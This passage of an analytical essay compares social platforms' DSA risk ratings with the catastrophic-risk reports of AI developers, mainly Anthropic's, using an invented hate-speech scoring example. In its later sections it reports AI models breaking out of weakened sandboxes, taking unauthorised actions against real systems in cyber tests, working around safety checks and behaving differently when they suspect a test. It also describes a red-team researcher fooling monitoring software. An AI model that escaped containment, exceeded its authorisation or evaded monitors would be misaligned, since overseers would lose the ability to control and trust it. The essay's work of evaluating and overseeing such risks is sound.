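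The contrast is greater for child sexual abuse images, which have their own criteria. Evidence that such images have been on a service normally means a rating of at least medium, and evidence of a significant amount means high. X's low rating in 2024 and 2025 would be very hard to defend under these criteria.

Some of Ofcom's wording is still loose. Ofcom gives figures for the size of a service, with more than 7 million monthly UK users suggesting high risk, but none for a "substantial" amount of illegal content. It also tells providers not to apply the criteria mechanically. The British public sees less than the European public, because providers must keep a record of the assessment but only certain categories of service have to publish a summary.

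The criteria did not prevent generous ratings. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025), a review of 104 records from the first year, found "notable issues" in how providers had assessed risks. One major platform rated itself low risk for every harm it analysed, according to *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), a briefing from the suicide prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation. No service considered itself high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content, as WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* reports.

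But the criteria gave Ofcom a basis for challenging the results. Resolver's *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, a blog post by a company that advises platforms, says Ofcom had substantive concerns about 11 providers and asked five to reconsider their risk levels. All later sent revised assessments or further information. Wiggin's *What can we learn*, a law firm's summary of the review, says Ofcom also praised a games company that rated its hate speech risk high despite having moderation and user controls.

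### Hate speech scored again, with invented numbers

These proposals can be combined. Take an invented social network whose users in the EU view posts 2 billion times a day. **All the figures for this network, including the thresholds, are made up.**

The harm is that someone in the EU sees a post that counts as illegal hate speech in their country. The measure is how many of every 100,000 post views are of such posts, with moderation running. Calls for violence are rarer and worse than other hate speech, so they also have a stricter limit of their own. The network publishes these thresholds before anyone draws a sample:

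| Level | All illegal hate speech, per 100,000 views | Calls for violence, per 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | under 1 | under 0.1 |
| **Medium** | 1 to under 10 | 0.1 to under 1 |
| **High** | 10 to under 100 | 1 to under 10 |
| **Critical** | 100 or more | 10 or more |

The threshold for each level is ten times the one below it, as IEC 31010 recommends, and "high" starts at 0.01 percent, the figure in Ofcom's example. The rating is based on the worse of the two results. If the range of uncertainty around a result extends into a higher level, the higher level applies.

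An auditor then draws 1 million views at random from the whole year and all EU countries. At 20 seconds per view, checking them would take about three full-time reviewers a year, plus lawyers for the doubtful cases. The reviewers find 60 views of illegal hate speech, of which 8 are calls for violence:

- **All illegal hate speech:** 6 per 100,000 views, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.6 to 7.7. This is medium.
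- **Calls for violence:** 0.8 per 100,000 views, with an interval of 0.3 to 1.6. The estimate is medium, but the interval reaches into high.

The rating is therefore high. The intervals cover only sampling error, not reviewers' mistakes, so the auditor should have two people independently check some of the views and should publish how often they disagree.

The network can also announce in advance which findings would force a high rating. In a sample of 1 million views, 4 calls for violence or 81 views of illegal hate speech of any kind would be enough. If the reviewers found no calls for violence in that sample, the interval would still extend to almost 0.4 per 100,000, which is in the medium range. To get a low rating, the network would need a sample of about 3.7 million views with no calls for violence. It therefore can't look safer by checking less, as a platform can when it relies on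 user reports.

The auditor next measures a control, here a filter that blocks suspicious posts before publication. The auditor samples 200,000 newly submitted posts, and reviewers judge them without knowing what the filter decided. They find 50 illegal posts, of which the filter blocked 30, or 60 percent (with an interval of 45 to 74 percent). Without the filter, all 50 would have appeared instead of 20. If the blocked posts had attracted as many views as the other illegal posts, hate speech would have made up about 15 of every 100,000 views instead of 6. The filter therefore keeps the overall figure at medium instead of high, but calls for violence are still rated high.

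The filter also blocked 10 lawful posts, a quarter of everything it stopped. Broughton Micova (2024) argues in *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* that targets for preventing exposure to terrorist content need to be balanced by targets for fundamental rights. The same applies to hate speech, because the network could easily reduce it by blocking far more lawful posts. The network should therefore also set a limit for wrongful blocking and report the result under freedom of expression.

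X's method gives a different answer. With the scores X gave itself for hate speech in 2023, the inherent risk is 5 × 3 = 15, or high, which becomes a 4. With "defined" controls, the residual risk is 4 × 3 = 12, or medium. The next table shows what happens if those scores stay the same while the findings change:

| Found in 1 million views | Rating by the invented thresholds | Rating by X's 2023 method |
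|---|---|---|
| **60 of illegal hate speech, including 3 calls for violence** | medium | medium |
| **60 of illegal hate speech, including 8 calls for violence** | high | medium |
| **1,200 of illegal hate speech, including 120 calls for violence** | critical | medium |

### Would this be safe and fair?

Measuring what happens without a safeguard can mean withholding it from some users, which would be indefensible for the worst harms. The filter test avoids this because the filter stays on and reviewers can remove any illegal posts they find. Some safeguards, such as a change to the recommender system, need an experiment. A platform can introduce the new safeguard for a random half of users first and compare the two groups, much as TikTok did with its screen-time tools. No user loses existing protection, though half wait longer for the new safeguard.

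Publishing the thresholds would barely help abusers, because knowing that a risk is rated high at 10 views in 100,000 doesn't help them get a post past the filter.

The strongest objection is that one scale can't suit every service. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues themselves say that there is no "one-size-fits-all" method for audits. A scale based on the share of views also treats large and small services alike. A share of 6 in 100,000 means 120,000 views of illegal hate speech a day on the invented network, but might mean one a week on a small forum. Ofcom might well rate the network high because of the number of views alone. A marketplace would need a different measure, such as the share of purchases that turn out to be unsafe.

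Platforms could set their own thresholds, as long as similar services measure the same harm in the same way. A lenient threshold would then do less damage, because readers who disagreed with it could apply a stricter one to the same figures. The European Board for Digital Services could recommend common measures. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* argues that the Board should have evaluated the safeguards it listed, since the Act requires it to identify best practices.

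## Do the risk reports of AI developers have the same problems?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also rate the risks of their own products, often in the same words as the platforms. They have a large advantage over the platforms because they can run a model thousands of times in a test environment, with its safeguards on or off, and count what it does. But turning those counts into a rating such as "low" still requires a judgement that outsiders can hardly check.

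### What the EU's code of practice requires

These models fall under the EU's AI Act, a separate law from the DSA that also regulates "systemic risk". As Hacker and colleagues explain, the AI Act ties the term to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The experts who led drafting of the safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

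A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what a developer should do before it releases a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. Test the model, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
3. Compare the results with limits set in advance, leaving a safety margin for errors, such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do.
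4. Release the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise hold it back, restrict it or add safeguards, and assess it again.

In the second step, developers have about as much freedom as the platforms. They can give the estimate as ranges of percentages and euros, as a pair of labels ("probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"), or as a single word such as "moderate". Such labels have the same faults as any ordinal scale.

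The third step goes further than anything the platforms had to do. For each risk, a developer normally has to define "measurable" tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. It also has to explain how these tiers keep the risk acceptable. Critics looked for such limits in the DSA reports and rarely found any.

However, the tiers mainly concern what a model can do, which is only part of the risk. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the danger also depends on how many people would try and what would stop them. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, before the code, developers usually compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. Experts at a June 2025 meeting, summarised by AIGI (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, wanted developers to estimate risk numerically wherever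 they could model it, and to use systematic qualitative modelling where they could not.

The developer then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. X, by contrast, never told readers what evidence would change one of its scores. The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge them for itself.

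### How Anthropic rates its models

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gives some of its risks an overall rating in words, so its reports are closely comparable to those of the platforms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developer did not intend. The worry is that such a model, working inside a powerful organisation, could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by falsifying safety research.

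| Date | What Anthropic rated | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2026** | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| **June 2026** | Claude Mythos 5 | very low |
| **August 2026** | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | low |
| **September 2026** | Claude Mythos 5.1 | low |
| **November 2026** | Claude Mythos 5.2 | low |

Anthropic gave the February rating in a report on sabotage, a narrower term for much the same threat. It raised its risk rating for Mythos 5 from "very low" to "low" within weeks, although the model had not changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes the new model's abilities and risks, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

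Anthropic deserves some credit for raising its rating from "very low" to "low", because it also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A company that cared only about appearances would have kept the lower rating. But the change seems to have had little consequence for Anthropic, since it released both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 with a rating of "low".

If the same evidence can support two ratings, the line between them can't be very sharp. In the system card for Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic (2026) mistakenly wrote "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. It corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, but seven weeks later, in the August report, it gave the rating as "low".

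### Are the words on the scale defined?

AI developers define some of their risk levels. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the first threshold but not the second. A reader who disagrees knows which claim to dispute, unlike a reader who disagrees with TikTok's "Medium" rating for all fundamental rights.

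Mowshowitz (2026), an AI commentator, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either, but asked what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures don't show whether 30 days, or a feasibility score of 5, would have changed the conclusion. Mowshowitz called such assessments "a function of vibes", though he thought they usually led to good decisions.

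The threshold for automated research is more precise, because it requires AI to double the pace of progress compared with the time before AI assistance. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

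METR could dispute this finding because the threshold was definite enough to test. X's auditors had no comparable threshold. Whether a threshold counts as crossed also depends on how the developer treats uncertainty. Under Ofcom's rule of choosing the higher level when in doubt, an estimate of 1.9 that might be as high as 3 would count as a doubling. Anthropic did not treat the threshold as crossed in November, and Mowshowitz objected.

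The overall misalignment rating has no such number to test. Anthropic supports it with eight main claims, worded in terms such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The company treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as the product of three factors, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Unlike X's scores, these are real quantities, so multiplying them makes sense in principle. But a reader who knows only that the factors are "low" or "somewhat low" can't work out the product.

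One of the eight claims is that it is "very unlikely" that Anthropic has missed severe misalignment that widely affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic bases this on four supporting claims, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four separate reasons can together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them does alone. However, the argument relies heavily on the assumption that the models can't hide misbehaviour well, and if that is wrong, several of the reasons fail at once.

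### Testing a model without its safeguards

An AI developer can test a model without safeguards, whereas a platform that rates inherent risk has to imagine its service without them. Anthropic trains "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. It also sells the same model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, the version for approved organisations, has looser ones.

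Testers can give the same tasks to versions of a model with different safeguards and measure the difference. Under the code, developers have to compare the risk with safeguards in place to what the fully tested model can do. They also have to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe. X needed a grade for how well it documents its controls because it could not make this kind of comparison.

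In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes one of the two versions it compares as having "more permissive safeguards" in one passage and "no safeguards" in another. Readers need to know which of these applied in each test to judge how much the safeguards achieve.

Testing a model without its safeguards also works better for misuse than for misalignment. A developer can switch off a filter that blocks questions about weapons, but it can't do the same with a model's tendency to cheat or exceed its instructions, because that tendency comes from training.

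A developer can use its judgement even when a test result is clear. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and no longer seemed able to distinguish between strong models. Both reasons are sensible, but a measurable threshold constrains a company less if the company can set the measurement aside after seeing the result.

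Such tests can themselves cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is weak evidence of how often the public version would do the same during ordinary office work.

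### What the 3.1 percent means

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 was less likely than its predecessor to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program away from the rest of a computer system. Anthropic tested this by weakening the sandbox and counting how often a model used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

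If the scenarios were comparable, Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary in the test less than a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. A platform that lowers a risk from "high" to "low" can't show a reduction that precisely. The figures also show that Mythos 5.2 did hardly better than Opus 5.5, which prevents an exaggerated claim about the improvement. An outside tester with the same scenarios could check whether the 3.1 percent figure was right.

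It is not a 3.1 percent probability of harm, though. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the scenarios offered an opportunity that may be rare in normal use. Reading a file outside the sandbox may also do no damage at all. To get from the test result to a yearly risk of catastrophe, one would need several other numbers. **In this example, every figure except the 3.1 percent is made up:**

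| | Hopeful assumptions | Gloomy assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model performs in a year | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Tasks that offer such an opportunity | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Times the model takes it (3.1 percent) | 310 | 310 |
| Times the monitoring misses it (1 in 10) | 31 | 31 |
| Chance that one missed case leads to catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Chance of catastrophe in a year** | **about 1 in 32,000** | **about 1 in 33** |

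The test result is the same in both columns, but the two risks differ by a factor of about 1,000 because of the one number that nobody can measure in a sandbox. Most people would call the first risk low and the second unacceptable.

The 3.1 percent may also be too low for the model's behaviour outside tests. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported. Anthropic had already listed the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes among the limitations of its August report. An auditor who samples YouTube videos doesn't have this problem, because the sampling doesn't make users behave better.

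### Harms that leave no daily count

An auditor can estimate the share of hate speech on a social network by sampling a million views, but AI developers have no comparable sample of catastrophes. To show by counting alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 a year, a developer would need about 3,000 years without one. Developers replace their models every few months, so no model is in use long enough to provide that record.

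Developers therefore have to count less serious events and base their arguments on those. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. It noted that the model did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. As with hateful posts on X, a tiny share can still mean many cases, since 0.01 percent of a billion responses is 100,000.

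Rare events are also hard to count reliably. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious.

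The first search gives a rate of one incident in 47,000 transcripts, and the second a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is so much lower mainly because Anthropic searched far more transcripts, many of them from quite different work. Neither figure is the probability that a model will misbehave when it has the chance. The wider search was still worth doing because it reduces the chance that Anthropic overlooked a similar case.

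Developers can test their safeguards more directly than they can measure catastrophic risk. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort (METR, 2026). But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have detected this almost immediately, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

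That is much better evidence than X's grades for its controls, since someone tried to defeat the safeguard. Its weak point is the assumption that a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, as the researcher's notes would have. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling the content of their reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

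A safeguard can also be documented but switched off. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on conversations with contractors, which totaled 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic downgraded its earlier verdict as a result. On X's scale, a filter with a written policy and a set process could have been graded "managed" throughout those eleven months.

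### Who reviews the rating?

Platforms must pay for an audit every year and publish the auditor's opinion. Under the code, developers must give the AI Office any available reports by outside evaluators. Except in unusual cases, they also may not delay publication of findings from people who test a released model by more than 30 business days.

Anthropic runs most of its tests itself but has had METR review several of its risk assessments. The reviews differed greatly in depth. METR (2026) received some unpublished evidence for its review of the report on Opus 4.6. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of the August misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped its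 publication but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions.

METR had better terms for the November review of automated research. It had extensive unpublished data, and although Anthropic could remove confidential information, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether this affected the findings. This was also the review in which METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. This is only one case, but it suggests that reviewers find more to object to when they have more access.

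In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR could not do this job because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

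The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, since a company can withdraw the permission its reviewer depends on. The criticism of METR's independence also applies to DSA auditors, because the platforms choose and pay them. Despite its ties, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a specific finding, while several DSA auditors declined to reach any conclusion.

Anthropic's August report also contains a review by Claude. The review may be useful, but it can't be an independent check on Anthropic because Claude is the company's own model.

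The strongest check on the platforms so far has been the Commission's test purchases from Temu. The AI Office could similarly repeat a developer's tests and show that a figure such as 3.1 percent was wrong, but it could not test whether "low" was the right rating for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### How far does the comparison with the DSA go?

Hacker and colleagues compare the DSA with the AI Act, but not the ratings that companies produce under the two laws. They conclude that the DSA is better at identifying systemic risk, because the AI Act focuses on the capabilities of single advanced models. Much of the harm they worry about arises when many AI systems interact or when institutions come to depend on these systems. A developer could rate each of its models accurately and still miss this kind of harm.

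They also report the criticism that the AI Act is "risk theatre", because its duties may give an impression of strong safety management while it remains uncertain what the risks are. Civil society groups have said much the same about the platforms' reports. They also cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that different disciplines can legitimately model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled method for choosing between the models. If so, a common scale would not by itself make two companies' ratings agree.

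The experts at AIGI's meeting looked instead to nuclear safety and aviation, where numerical estimates of risk are best practice. For catastrophic harm this is the more natural comparison, since a nuclear accident is also rare and severe. But engineers can use long experience with similar parts to estimate how often a pump or valve fails. An AI developer has a few months of experience with each model, and the model may behave differently in situations that resemble a test. Until developers have better evidence, "low" in an AI risk report is closer to a platform's "low" than to an engineer's estimate.

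The two kinds of report are also starting to cover the same products. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, an AI model on X that produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent. A platform would assess this as a risk of its service, while a developer would assess it as a risk of its model. OpenAI will have to do both, now that ChatGPT also falls under the DSA's strictest rules.
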